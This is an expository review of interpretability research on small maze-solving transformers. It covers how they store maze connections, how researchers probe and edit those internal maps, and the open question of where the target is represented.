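# How transformers trained on mazes and graphs represent and use the target

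## The task, the models and the question

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers, and their inner workings are hard to trace, partly because nobody can list in advance what a model of ordinary text ought to represent. Some researchers therefore study much smaller transformers on puzzles with a known structure, such as mazes. A maze is a small graph, meaning a set of points with links between some of them. Ordinary algorithms can easily find the shortest route through it, so a researcher studying a maze-solving network knows the right answer and what information the network would need to reach it.

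The network receives the maze as text that lists which cells connect, the cell to start from (the origin) and the cell to reach (the target). It then writes out a path, cell by cell. When the connections allow more than one move, the target determines which one the path should take. Researchers have found maps of the connections inside such networks, but how the networks use the target is harder to establish.

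### A maze as a string of tokens

*maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) documents the software library that supplies the mazes for the main maze studies. The library's text format has four parts, starting with a list of connections. Each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The library shuffles the connections, and either cell of a pair may come first, so the order of the text carries no information about the layout. The origin comes next, then the target, and then the path, each between an opening and a closing marker. The text shows walls only as connections missing from the list.

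Each cell has its own token. For convenience, people write it as a row and a column, counting from zero at the top left. Before training, the token for (0,0) is no more similar to the token for (0,1) than to the token for (2,2), so the network has to learn from examples which cells are neighbours.

Take a 3×3 maze with eight connections: (0,0)–(0,1), (0,1)–(1,1), (1,1)–(2,1), (2,1)–(2,0), (0,1)–(0,2), (0,2)–(1,2), (1,2)–(2,2) and (0,0)–(1,0). Drawn out, it looks like this:

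```
(0,0)---(0,1)---(0,2)
  |       |       |
(1,0)   (1,1)   (1,2)
          |       |
(2,0)---(2,1)   (2,2)
```

With the origin at (0,0) and the target at (2,0), the prompt has 41 tokens: 34 for the connection list and its two markers, three for the origin, three for the target, and one marker that opens the path. The correct continuation is (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0) and a closing marker.

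The target (2,0) is two rows directly below the origin (0,0). A solver that moved straight towards it would reach a dead end at (1,0), because no connection joins (1,0) to (2,0). Tracing back from the target works better. The target connects only to (2,1), which leads to (1,1), then (0,1), then the origin. Reversing that chain gives the path. The same problem arises in larger mazes. In the library's own 5×5 illustration, the target is the cell directly below the origin, but a wall separates them and the route takes 15 steps.

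If the target changes to (1,0) while the map and origin stay the same, the correct first step is down to (1,0) instead of right to (0,1).

The target matters only at forks, where the path has more than one legal next step, and at the end, where the path has to stop. This maze has two forks on the way to (2,0). At (0,0), seven of the eight possible targets require a step to (0,1), and only (1,0) requires the other branch. At (0,1), three of the six targets further on require a step to (1,1) and three require a step to (0,2). A network could therefore do rather well at the first fork by preferring the branch with more cells behind it and ignoring the target, which makes a high score at forks weaker evidence that the network uses the target.

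### Inside the network

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained networks of fewer than ten million parameters by next-token prediction on millions of solved mazes in this format. Training adjusts a network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. To test a network, they gave it the prompt and took its most probable token at each step until it produced the marker that closes a path. This procedure doesn't force the output to be legal, so a poorly trained network can write a path that runs through walls, or no path at all.

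The network begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. A stack of layers, six to twelve of them in the main maze models, then works on these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the standard picture. Each token position has a running total, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that total. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, then

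h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head assigns weights that sum to one to the positions it has access to, then copies over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can separate out what each head contributed.

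In these models a position can receive information only from itself and from earlier positions. The connection list precedes the target in the prompt, so nothing the network computes at the connection list, including any map of the maze, can depend on the target. The network can combine such a map with the target only at the target's own tokens or later. In a network that solves mazes, the map and the target must jointly affect the final residual stream at the position from which the network predicts the next cell, because the prediction comes from that stream alone. For example, once the network has written (0,0) in the 3×3 maze, the stream there has to differ between target (2,0) and target (1,0). One bit that encodes right or down would be enough, so the stream need not identify the target itself.

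### Reading a network and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable, such as which cell is the target, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in an easily readable form. Failure is less informative because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the structure may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a check. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels shows little about the network.

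Three other tools change the activity directly. Ablation removes a component, or a direction in the residual stream, so the researcher can see which behaviour is lost. To remove a direction w, the usual method subtracts the part of the stream h that lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / w·w) w.

Activation patching replaces internal activity with activity recorded on another input. A researcher might run the 3×3 maze with target (2,0) but insert, at one layer and one position, the activity from a run with target (1,0). A natural measure is the network's score for (0,1) minus its score for (1,0). The effect of the patch is this difference in the normal run minus the difference in the patched run. Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activity to push behaviour in a predicted way.

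Probes and interventions can give very different results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image transformer that they had trained to count shapes. In its middle layers, they took the activity at one shape in a two-shape picture and patched it into the matching place in a one-shape picture. The answer changed from one to two, even though probes at such positions could barely read the count. In the final layers, probes read the count there with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching had no effect because the network no longer used the information at those positions. The model is small, its task is not maze solving, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the mismatch preliminary. But the result shows that an accurate probe for the target in a maze network would be weak evidence that the network uses the target where the probe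 finds it, since the target could be left over from earlier processing.

Ablation results can also mislead, because if a researcher removes the target from one place and the path stays correct, the model may have used a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues make this point about removing any information that a probe has located. It is relevant here because the target token remains in the prompt, where attention heads in later layers can read it again.

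### What the target might do

A network that solves mazes reliably must depend on the target, since the same map with a different target needs a different path. The prompt contains the target as a single token, which one attention head can copy forward. We should therefore expect to find the target inside the network, and finding it may show only that a head copied a token. The open question is which internal variable carries the target to the point where the network chooses a step, and what that variable does.

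The target might start a search. The most literal version is backward chaining, the method that solved the 3×3 maze above by tracing back from the target, and researchers have found a form of it in a transformer trained on trees. The target might instead select an entry in a stored table. If every training example used the 3×3 maze, the weights could hold the right next step for each of the 72 pairings of a current cell with a different target. The target might also provide a direction, like a compass heading, as researchers found in a model of Manhattan taxi rides. Or it might play no part at forks and only tell the network when to stop. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues suggested that their networks might use the target both to choose at forks and to recognise the end of the path, but they had not yet tested either idea by intervention.

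These possibilities make different predictions about the 3×3 maze:

| What the target does | First step, target (2,0) | First step, target (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a search of the map | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| Selects an entry in a table for this maze | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| Gives a straight-line direction | (1,0), a dead end | (1,0) |
| Only triggers the stop | whichever branch the network favours | the same branch |

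Search and table agree on both targets, so distinguishing them requires changing the map. Removing the connection (0,0)–(1,0) and adding (1,0)–(2,0) makes the route to (1,0) begin at (0,1) and go all the way round. A search over the connections in the prompt would find the new route, whereas a table fixed in the weights would still give the old step. A correct choice does not always rule out a compass either. At the second fork on the way to (2,0), the compass's straight-line rule happens to favour the correct step, (1,1), over (0,2). Only forks where the correct step leads away from the target can distinguish a compass from a search.

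### Three tests

The question is whether target information is present at the position where the network chooses the next step. Activity at the target's own token will identify the target, and activity at the marker after it may too, so the informative position is the last cell written so far, just before a fork. A variable there that identifies the target as (2,0) could still be an input to a search, whereas one that contains only "go right" is the result of a finished computation.

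Does changing the information there change the path as predicted? The prediction has to be specific. If a researcher replaces target (2,0) with (1,0) inside the network, the path should go from (0,0) to (1,0) and stop. A garbled path would be a much weaker result, because it would show only that the edit did damage. Some replacements should not change the first step. If (2,2) replaces (2,0), the path should still go to (0,1), but then turn towards (0,2) instead of following the old route.

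Editing the target should leave the map representation intact. If the edited network jumps straight from (0,0) to (2,0), or walks through the wall below (1,0), it is no longer following the maze's connections, even if the path ends in the right place, and the edit may have altered the map along with the target. In a clean result, every step is legal and a probe can read the connections as well as before. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran the reverse experiment in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They switched on a single maze connection in a network's internal representation without changing the prompt, and in many cases the path changed to suit the new map. If the target has its own variable, a researcher should be able to move the target without changing the map.

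Presence and use are standard requirements in the philosophy of representation. Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that an internal pattern represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) turns these conditions into experimental tests. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, and a drop in performance after the information is removed is evidence that the system uses it. If pushing a mistaken internal value towards the truth improves performance, that is evidence of misrepresentation.

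The last of Harding's conditions, misrepresentation, has a direct counterpart in mazes, where writing the correct target into a network that has taken a wrong path should repair the path. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including misrepresentation among the criteria. Harding's conditions don't include a check for whether editing one variable has disrupted another, and that check is hard to do without when a path depends on two things at once.

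### A target in the prompt and a goal in the weights

Some papers call the target the network's goal. In a stronger sense of the word, a goal is something that training has fixed in a model and that the model pursues whatever its instructions are. The target in these mazes is not a goal in that sense. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a library that draws the two endpoints of each path uniformly at random from the connected cells of the maze. Training over many mazes therefore favors no particular cell. It gives the model a general disposition to write a legal path that ends at whichever cell the prompt names.

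If the target had been (2,0) in every training example, the network could have learned to head for (2,0) without reading the target, and its answers on familiar mazes would match those of a network that does read it. Changing the target to (1,0) would reveal the difference, because a network that had learned to head for (2,0) regardless would still set off through (0,1).

Test mazes, like training mazes, can hide this difference. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) gave general language models mazes in nearly the same format, but always put the origin and the target at opposite corners of the grid. A solver that always headed for the corner opposite the origin would do as well on those mazes as one that looked up the target.

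The distinction also limits what a successful intervention can establish. If a network takes its target from the prompt, overwriting the target inside the network changes only the path for that prompt. The network keeps its trained tendency to go to whichever cell the prompt names, and will do so again on the next prompt.

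## The first maze transformers: a readable map and a head that attends to the target

The research on maze transformers began as a project on search. In the proposal *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Michael Ivanitskiy, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics, argued that a transformer that reliably solves mazes must in some sense have solved the maze by the time it outputs the first token of the path. If two first steps both look plausible and the model keeps picking the right one, it must already have computed where each leads. This is right about the first fork, where the model has to identify which branch contains the target. But the model need not have the whole path at that point, because it runs through all its layers again before every later step and could resolve the later forks when it reaches them.

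Ivanitskiy later led a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In May 2023 the team published its plan, *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, by tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, some of them writing under forum names. Mesa-optimisation occurs when a trained model itself looks for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one that training rewarded. The team hoped to learn what this process looks like inside a model by studying a small one that searches a maze. They counted a model as searching if it considers possible future steps while it decides on the next one. The alternative was a collection of heuristics, such as memorised solutions to patterns that recur across mazes. They thought it fairly plausible that their models would learn no systematic search.

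The plan listed guesses about what the team might find inside the model. Some attention heads might pick out neighbouring cells, and a circuit of at least two attention layers might determine which of those neighbours connect. The model might discard dead ends, or follow several paths in parallel. The team also guessed that the model represents the target explicitly in some of its layers. If so, a researcher might overwrite that representation and send the model to a different cell. The team called this goal retargeting and described it as an exciting experiment for the long run.

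This guess built on earlier work by Alexander Turner and others on a convolutional network that receives a maze as an image and moves through it towards a piece of cheese. In the paper that followed in October, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues identified eleven channels that track the cheese, and they could often redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. A transformer that reads a shuffled list of connections has no internal grid where a target could appear in the same way, so the team studying the transformer had to look for the target in other ways.

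### Two models

In December 2023 Ivanitskiy and colleagues reported on two models. They trained the smaller one, *hallway*, on three million mazes without forks, each a single winding corridor in which no cell has more than two connections. They trained the larger one, *jirpy*, on six passes through a set of five million mazes of varying sizes with many forks.

Hallway has six layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and jirpy has twelve layers and about 9.6 million. The paper's appendix swaps the two parameter counts, apparently by mistake. A standard transformer layer with vectors of length d has roughly 12d² weights, which gives about 1.2 million for hallway's six layers (d = 128) and about 9.4 million for jirpy's twelve (d = 256). Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues also give the smaller figure for hallway in their poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*.

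In a corridor, a model needs the target only to determine which way to start and where to stop. Jirpy also needs it at every fork.

The models' training also differed in which errors it penalised. Hallway's training penalised errors on the whole sequence, including the connection list, whose random order is largely unpredictable, while Jirpy's penalised errors only on the path. The forks are therefore one of several possible reasons when one model has something the other lacks.

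### A map at a single token

To look for a map, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the marker that opens the path, the last token of the prompt. They trained a separate probe for each layer, each cell and each of the four directions. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream at the marker after layer ℓ, and p(ℓ, x, y, d) is the probe for the wall on side d of cell (x, y), the probe reports a wall when

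h(ℓ) · p(ℓ, x, y, d) > 0.5.

For a 6×6 maze, this makes 144 probes at each layer, and 1,728 over jirpy's twelve layers.

In jirpy the probes worked best at layer 2, where they were right more than 90 per cent of the time, and their accuracy declined in later layers. In a wider set of models, five both solved mazes well and had a readable map. The probes worked best at layer 2 in four of these and at layer 3 in the fifth. In models that solved mazes poorly, the best probes tended to be in later layers and never exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

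Some of this accuracy requires no information about the particular maze, because the outer walls are always there and a probe for one of them can be right by always predicting a wall. A 6×6 maze without loops has 35 of 60 possible connections, so probes that always predicted outer walls and never predicted inner ones would get 94 of the 144 readings right, or 65 per cent. Jirpy's probes did much better. But at 90 per cent accuracy, about 14 readings in each maze would be wrong, enough to misplace several walls, so the claim that one token's activity faithfully reconstructs the entire maze is slightly overstated.

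The probes found the map at the marker that opens the path, where the model doesn't need it yet. The correct next token there is always the origin, which the model can copy from the prompt without using any information about the walls. The model first has to choose a move one position later, at the origin. Later positions can retrieve the map from the marker through attention, but the probes don't test whether they do.

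The marker also comes after the target, so the same vector could contain both the map and the target. The paper's probes were only for walls. In its plan, the team had also proposed a probe for each cell to predict whether that cell would be on the future path. These probes would have revealed more about the target, because the future path depends on both the map and the target.

A second kind of spatial structure appeared in the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each cell. After training, cells near each other on the grid had embeddings close to each other, although the correlation held only for short distances. Because the embeddings are the same for every maze, they can only encode the grid, not the walls of a particular maze. This would still let a model judge whether one nearby cell is closer to the target than another without using the walls, as in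 the compass-like use of the target described earlier.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained probes on copies of both models saved during training. Jirpy's map became more readable in the same periods in which its performance rose most sharply. They called this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map plays a causal role, and compared it to grokking, an abrupt improvement in a network's performance on new examples. The map and the performance could also have improved together because both depend on something else the network was learning. In their wider set of models, some solved mazes well without a map that the probes could read, though the very best models all had one. Spies and colleagues later reported that Ivanitskiy's group had struggled to edit the map along directions found by linear probes.

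Hallway never developed a clear linear map. The poster concludes that such maps don't form in transformers that only need to follow paths. This is plausible, because a model can follow a corridor by looking up only the current cell's connections, but it needs to know what lies beyond each branch to choose between them. However, hallway is also an eighth of jirpy's size and had a different training signal, so comparing the two models can't establish that forks produce the map.

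### From connections to a legal step

The evidence for the plan's guess about neighbouring cells was stronger than expected. In the hallway model, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an "adjacency head" (head 3 in layer 5, the last layer, counting from zero) that attends mostly to cells one step from the current position along the maze's connections. It attends much less to cells that are just as near on the grid but behind a wall. Across 200 mazes, the head also placed some attention on cells three, five or more steps away along the path. Cells that touch on the grid are always an odd number of steps apart along any path, so some of this attention may go to neighbours behind walls.

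An adjacency head can identify the legal moves, but adjacency alone doesn't determine which one is correct. In the middle of a corridor, the current cell has two connected neighbours, and the model has just come from one of them, so excluding visited cells leaves only one move. At the first step, the model has visited neither neighbour, so the choice between them must depend on the target.

The team located this head with a method called direct logit attribution. A transformer's score for each possible next token comes from comparing the final residual stream with a vector for that token. The method makes the same comparison with one head's output alone, to see how much that head raises the score of the correct token. For head j in layer ℓ, the team calculated

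C(ℓ, j) = average of LayerNorm(R(ℓ, j)) · (E(c) − r(c)).

Here R(ℓ, j) is the head's output, and LayerNorm rescales it as the network would. E(c) is the vector for the correct next token c, and r(c) is the average of the vectors for all the other tokens. The average runs over many mazes.

The choice of r(c) limits what the method can reveal about the target. In the 3×3 maze from the previous section, the model is at (0,0) and the target is at (2,0). The correct step is (0,1), and the only other legal step is (1,0). A head that raised the scores of both cells equally would receive a high C, because both would score well above the average token, even though the head did not help choose between them. To find the heads that use the target to choose the step, one would compare the score for (0,1) only with the score for (1,0).

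Direct logit attribution also misses indirect contributions. An early head that fetches the target for a later head to use may contribute little directly to the final scores. The team treated their results as correlational and left ablations for future work.

They also applied the tuned lens to jirpy. For each layer, they trained a linear transformation to estimate the final residual stream from the one at that layer, then read off which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. After the first layer, the stream already contained much information about whether the next token would be a cell. After layer 2, where the wall probes worked best, connected neighbours became more probable relative to neighbours behind walls, and later layers increased the difference.

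This ties the map to the model's predictions more closely than the probes do, because the lens shows emerging predictions at positions along the path. But the team summed the probability of all connected neighbours, so the result shows roughly when the model settles on a legal step, not when it settles on the correct one. If they had separated the correct neighbour from the other legal ones at each fork, the layer where their probabilities diverged would have been a good place to look for the target's influence.

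### A head that attends to the target

The evidence on the target itself is limited. In the hallway model, head 2 in layer 1 attends to the end-of-target marker, which comes right after the target cell in the prompt. It did so consistently across the single-step tasks the team tested, such as writing the origin, taking the first step and ending the path.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggested that this head is part of an induction head working in reverse. An ordinary induction head completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, it finds the earlier A and copies B. This takes two heads in different layers, one to record at each position which token came before, and another to find the match and copy. In the reverse version, once the model has found the closing marker, a later head could attend to the token just before it, which is always the target,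 and supply the target at forks and at the end of the path.

This is a reasonable guess, but an attention pattern shows only where a head takes information from, not what it takes. If a head in layer 0 attends one token back, the position of the closing marker could already contain a copy of the target cell after that layer. Head 2 would then deliver the target's identity directly, and the model would need no later head. Or the position might contain nothing about the target, and head 2 might copy only the fact that the marker is there. Head 2 could even be idle, because a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something, and a marker that occurs in every prompt is a convenient place. The consistency across tasks fits this possibility rather well, because the model doesn't need the target to write the origin or to take a step in the middle of a corridor.

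No ablation tested any of this, though simple experiments could have. A researcher could train a probe for the target at the current position, before and after head 2 adds its output, or patch in the head's output from a run with a different target. If the head supplies the target information used to choose the path, hallway should set off in the other direction whenever the new target is on the other side of the origin, and stop at the new target. If only the stopping point changed, the head would help end the path but not choose it.

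Another head, head 0 in layer 5, may be relevant to stopping. It attends to earlier occurrences of the current cell, and mainly to the target's position in the prompt. The current cell matches the cell at that position only when the path has reached the target, so this attention could serve as a stop signal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the pattern to explain why the head contributes nothing when the model writes the origin, but did not test it as a stop signal.

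On 6×6 corridors, Hallway took the correct first step 71.5 per cent of the time, which gives little reason to think that it uses the target well at the start of a path. If the origin and target are random cells, a solver that ignored the target and always set off towards the longer end of the corridor would be right at least 75 per cent of the time, since more of the possible targets lie on that side. Hallway may not have followed this rule, which requires some idea of the corridor's length, but its score is no evidence that the target determined its direction.

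### Reaching the target through walls

Ivanitskiy and colleagues ran each model on 256 mazes of each kind and scored its complete paths in three ways. A path is legal if it never goes through a wall, though it may double back. It reaches the target if it ends there, whatever route the model took. It is exactly correct if it matches the shortest path at every step.

| Model and mazes | Legal | Reaches target | Exactly correct |
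|---|---|---|---|
| Jirpy, 6×6 without loops | 84.0% | 99.2% | 82.4% |
| Jirpy, 7×7 without loops | 29.7% | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Jirpy, 6×6 with some loops | 87.1% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| Jirpy, 7×7 with some loops | 26.6% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| Hallway, 6×6 corridors | 54.3% | 87.1% | 38.3% |
| Hallway, 6×6 without loops | 37.5% | 94.5% | 24.2% |
| Hallway, 7×7 with some loops | 74.2% | 28.9% | 17.6% |

In mazes with loops there can be more than one shortest path, so the last column understates the success rate there.

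On 6×6 mazes without loops, jirpy's path went through a wall in 16.0 per cent of runs but missed the target in only 0.8 per cent, so at least 95 per cent of the illegal paths still ended at the target. On 7×7 mazes, the share of legal paths fell by 54 percentage points, while the share that reached the target fell by less than one. So whatever makes jirpy's paths end at the target does not depend on a legal route through the maze.

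One explanation is that the target influences the whole path independently of the map. The model would raise the scores of cells that lie towards the target, and occasionally this would outweigh the evidence of a wall. The embeddings contain enough geometry to make this possible for nearby cells. Another explanation is that the model has learned that the last cell before the closing marker is the target, as it is in every training example. Such a model could follow a path into the wrong part of the maze, run out of legal moves, and then write the target and stop.

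The second explanation fits better with what is known about jirpy on 6×6 mazes. Every training path in a maze without loops has three properties: each step follows a connection, no cell occurs twice, and the last cell is the target. A model that has taken a wrong turn into a dead end has to break at least one of these by going back, going through a wall, or stopping in the wrong place, and the training data contains no examples of any of these. Jirpy usually went through a wall and still ended at the target. The team noted that the models' outputs often consist of an invalid path followed by the target and the closing marker, and that some of the paths reach the target from a dead end.

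The single-step tests also suggest that the trouble starts with a wrong turn. In these tests, the model receives the correct path up to some point and must supply the next token. On 6×6 mazes without loops, jirpy was right 86.7 per cent of the time at the first step and 99.2 per cent of the time at a random later cell before the end. Correct paths in such mazes often lead away from the target for a while. If the target's pull were strong enough to override walls, the model should make errors on those stretches, but it was wrong at only 0.8 per cent of the later cells tested.

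The 7×7 results are harder to interpret. Jirpy got only 88.7 per cent of the random later steps right on these mazes, so its errors were no longer confined to the start. Its training mazes were densely connected only within 6×6 areas. A full 7×7 maze without loops has 48 connections instead of 35, which makes the connection list 52 tokens longer. Spies and colleagues later found that a similar maze model, which had learned a separate vector for each position in the prompt, failed on mazes with more connections than its training mazes had. If jirpy failed for the same reason, its map of a 7×7 maze may have been poor from the outset. It could still have copied the target, because the markers on either side identify it in a prompt of any length. A pull towards the target might then have influenced the path more than it did on 6×6 mazes.

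Classifying the illegal steps could distinguish the two explanations. If the target pulls on the path, illegal steps should mostly go through a single wall to a neighbouring cell in the target's direction. If the model is simply ending the path, they should jump straight to the target from any distance. The published figures count illegal paths but don't classify their steps this way.

Jirpy's complete paths are strong evidence that it uses the target at forks, despite what the walls might suggest. Its first steps alone are weak evidence, since a solver that always entered the branch with the most cells would get 60 of the 72 possible first steps right in the 3×3 maze, or 83 per cent, close to jirpy's 86.7 per cent on larger mazes. But that solver would complete only 42 of the 72 paths, or 58 per cent, even if it always stopped on reaching the target, and a 6×6 maze has more places to go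 wrong. Jirpy's 82.4 per cent would be very hard to explain unless the target influenced its choices at forks. Jirpy therefore combines the map and the target somewhere, but the 2023 experiments did not show where.

On 7×7 mazes with loops, hallway failed in the opposite way to jirpy, which can reach the target without following connections. Hallway's paths were legal 74.2 per cent of the time but reached the target only 28.9 per cent of the time, so at least 45 per cent of them were legal and ended somewhere else. This is only weak evidence that a model can follow connections without heading for the target, because hallway's results changed so much with maze size. On 6×6 mazes with loops, it reached the target in 92.6 per cent of runs and stayed legal in only 49.6 per cent. Neither size of maze resembles the corridors that hallway trained on.

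### The map in one model, the target head in the other

These findings come from two models, so they do not show that either model assembles a map by layer 2, fetches the target with one head, and uses an adjacency head to combine them into a legal step in the right direction. The wall probes and tuned lens results describe jirpy. The adjacency head and the head that attends to the target belong to hallway, which has no clear linear map and whose training never required it to choose between branches beyond the first step. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not report a target-attending head in jirpy, although jirpy's behaviour shows that it needs one or something equivalent.

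So the "Targets" hypothesis from the team's plan was still open at the end of 2023, and the poster listed retargeting among the next steps. *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, a later proposal from the group, still treated it as an open question whether transformers have internal goal representations. The group's next paper examined the map first.

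## Editing the map inside a maze transformer

The 2023 wall probes could read a map in jirpy but did not show whether jirpy used it. Spies and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested this in a December 2024 paper (revised March 2025). They edited individual connections in a network's internal map, without changing the prompt or its target, and checked whether the path changed to match the edited map.

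They trained many networks with different settings and picked the best solver for each of two ways of encoding a token's position in the prompt. One, nicknamed Stan, has a separate learned vector for every position. The other, Terry, uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are instead of their absolute positions. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters, roughly twice as many as jirpy. Stan has slightly more than Terry because of its 512 position vectors, each with 512 numbers. Stan solved 96.6 per cent of mazes and Terry 94.3 per cent.

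The training mazes had no loops. Some were 5×5 mazes with every cell connected, and others were 6×6 mazes with fewer connections, all placed on a 7×7 grid so that every cell's token would appear in training. When Spies and colleagues tested the networks on mazes with more connections than any in training, only networks with rotary positions could solve any of them, a difference that matters for the editing experiments.

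### How the first layer stores a connection

Each connection in the prompt ends with a semicolon, and its two cells are one and three tokens before that semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to one or both of these positions. After this layer, the semicolon's position holds a record of the connection, although the semicolon token carries no information about the maze.

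Stan's heads divide the cells into even and odd, like the two colours of a chessboard. A cell is even if its row and column add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Head 3 attends mostly to even cells and head 7 to odd ones, while head 5 more often splits its attention and sometimes fills in for head 7. Neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so the heads together collect both ends of any connection. They also produce much the same result whether the prompt lists (0,0)–(1,0) or (1,0)–(0,0), which is useful because the library shuffles that order. Terry's heads seem to specialise by parity only within small regions of the grid, and their pattern is much less clear.

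After about the hundredth token, the three heads in Stan shift their attention to five and seven tokens back, where the cells of the previous connection are. A fully connected 5×5 maze has 24 connections, so its list ends just before that point, and Stan could have learned to handle later positions only from the 6×6 mazes. This may be related to the shift, which Spies and colleagues don't explain.

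Hallway's target head showed how little an attention pattern reveals about what a head copies. For the semicolon heads, Spies and colleagues calculated the copied content directly. If t(c) is the embedding of cell c, W(h) is the matrix that turns it into the output of head h, and a(h, c) is the attention that the head pays to that cell, then the heads together write

Σ a(h, c) W(h) t(c)

at the semicolon, where the sum runs over Stan's three heads and the two cells of the connection. This gives a predicted direction in the residual stream for every connection. To check the prediction, they needed to find the connections in the stream by some other method.

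### Finding the connections with a sparse autoencoder

They used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks a vector of activity down into parts. The idea behind it is that a network can store more features than its residual stream has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) sets out a common version:

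z = TopK(Ex + b)
x̂ = Dz + b′

Here x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and z lists how active each feature is. E and D are learned matrices, b and b′ are learned offsets, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Instead of TopK, Spies and colleagues used a training penalty that discourages using many features at once. Their dictionaries had 2,048 features for a stream of 512 numbers, and on average about 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan.

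An autoencoder that loses information would be a poor tool for editing, so they also ran the networks with the reconstruction in place of the real activity after the first layer. The average error on the tokens did not change in either network. This is reassuring for Stan, because replacing the activity with zeros raised its error from 6.35 to 8.61. It is weaker evidence for Terry, whose error rose only from 8.18 to 8.52 when the activity was replaced with zeros. Better evidence for Terry is a worked example in which the reconstruction left the network's path through the maze unchanged.

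Unlike a linear probe, the autoencoder is trained without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Spies and colleagues first compared the features' activations in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for only some connections, because many features changed together, including some that they thought helped represent the path.

For each possible connection, they then trained a decision tree to predict whether the connection was present from the features active at its semicolon. Each tree was trained on 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. A decision tree classifies an example by comparing one number at a time with a threshold, so a researcher can see exactly which numbers it used.

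In Terry, a single feature was nearly always enough for each connection. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, each connection required two features: one specific to that connection and a generic one, feature 1422, shared by all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan showed the same arrangement.

The predicted directions from Stan's heads matched the features very closely, but only after Spies and colleagues subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature from each specific one. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best match. This makes the agreement look a little better, but a single number fitted to all the connections could hardly produce it alone. They also replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without the connection, and the features for that connection changed. In Stan, the effects followed the same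 chessboard pattern. Terry's heads also affected the features, but with no obvious division of labour.

Spies and colleagues suggest that Stan needs the generic feature because Stan doesn't fully separate the map from information about position. They think this also explains why Ivanitskiy and colleagues could not edit the map along directions found by linear probes, since such an edit would disturb the generic feature too. They may be right, but the location of the edit might matter just as much. The earlier probes read the map at the marker that opens the path. If jirpy also stored each connection at its semicolon, later layers could read the connections there and be unaffected by an edit at the marker.

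### Switching a connection on and off

Once a connection has its own feature, editing the map is simple. If feature i has activity z(i) and direction d(i), setting its activity to a new value v changes the reconstructed stream by

(v − z(i)) d(i).

Spies and colleagues switched a connection off by setting its feature to zero. They switched one on by raising its feature to the highest value they had seen it take in a small set of mazes. A connection that isn't in the maze has no semicolon in the prompt, so they raised its feature at every semicolon. Switching a connection on is a form of steering along a direction from the autoencoder.

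In the 3×3 maze, the path from the origin at (0,0) to the target at (2,0) runs through (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1). Suppose a researcher switches on the connection between (1,0) and (2,0). The shortest path is now (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), so a successful edit would change the network's first step from (0,1) to (1,0), even though the new connection doesn't touch the origin. A network that used the edit only to decide whether the wall beside its current cell was open would still move first to (0,1). To choose (1,0), it has to take account of a connection further ahead.

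Spies and colleagues tested each connection on 200 examples and counted only mazes that the network had solved before the edit. An edit succeeded if the network then behaved as though the maze had changed in the intended way. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases and every removal failed. Adding connections also worked better than removing them in Terry. In their illustrated example, switching on feature 250 sends Terry along a new path through the connection that the feature represents.

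A success rate of 35 per cent is low for an edit to a map that the network is supposed to rely on, but an edit with no effect would have left the path unchanged, and random damage would rarely produce a particular new route. It is also surprising that Stan can sometimes use an extra connection that exists only in its internal activity, because it fails when its prompt lists more connections than its training prompts did. An extra connection in the prompt pushes the origin, the target and the path four tokens later, towards positions for which Stan's learned vectors have had little or no training. The internal edit adds the connection without moving any tokens. Stan's trouble with larger mazes therefore seems to come at least partly from the tokens' positions, and not only from a limit on how many connections it can use.

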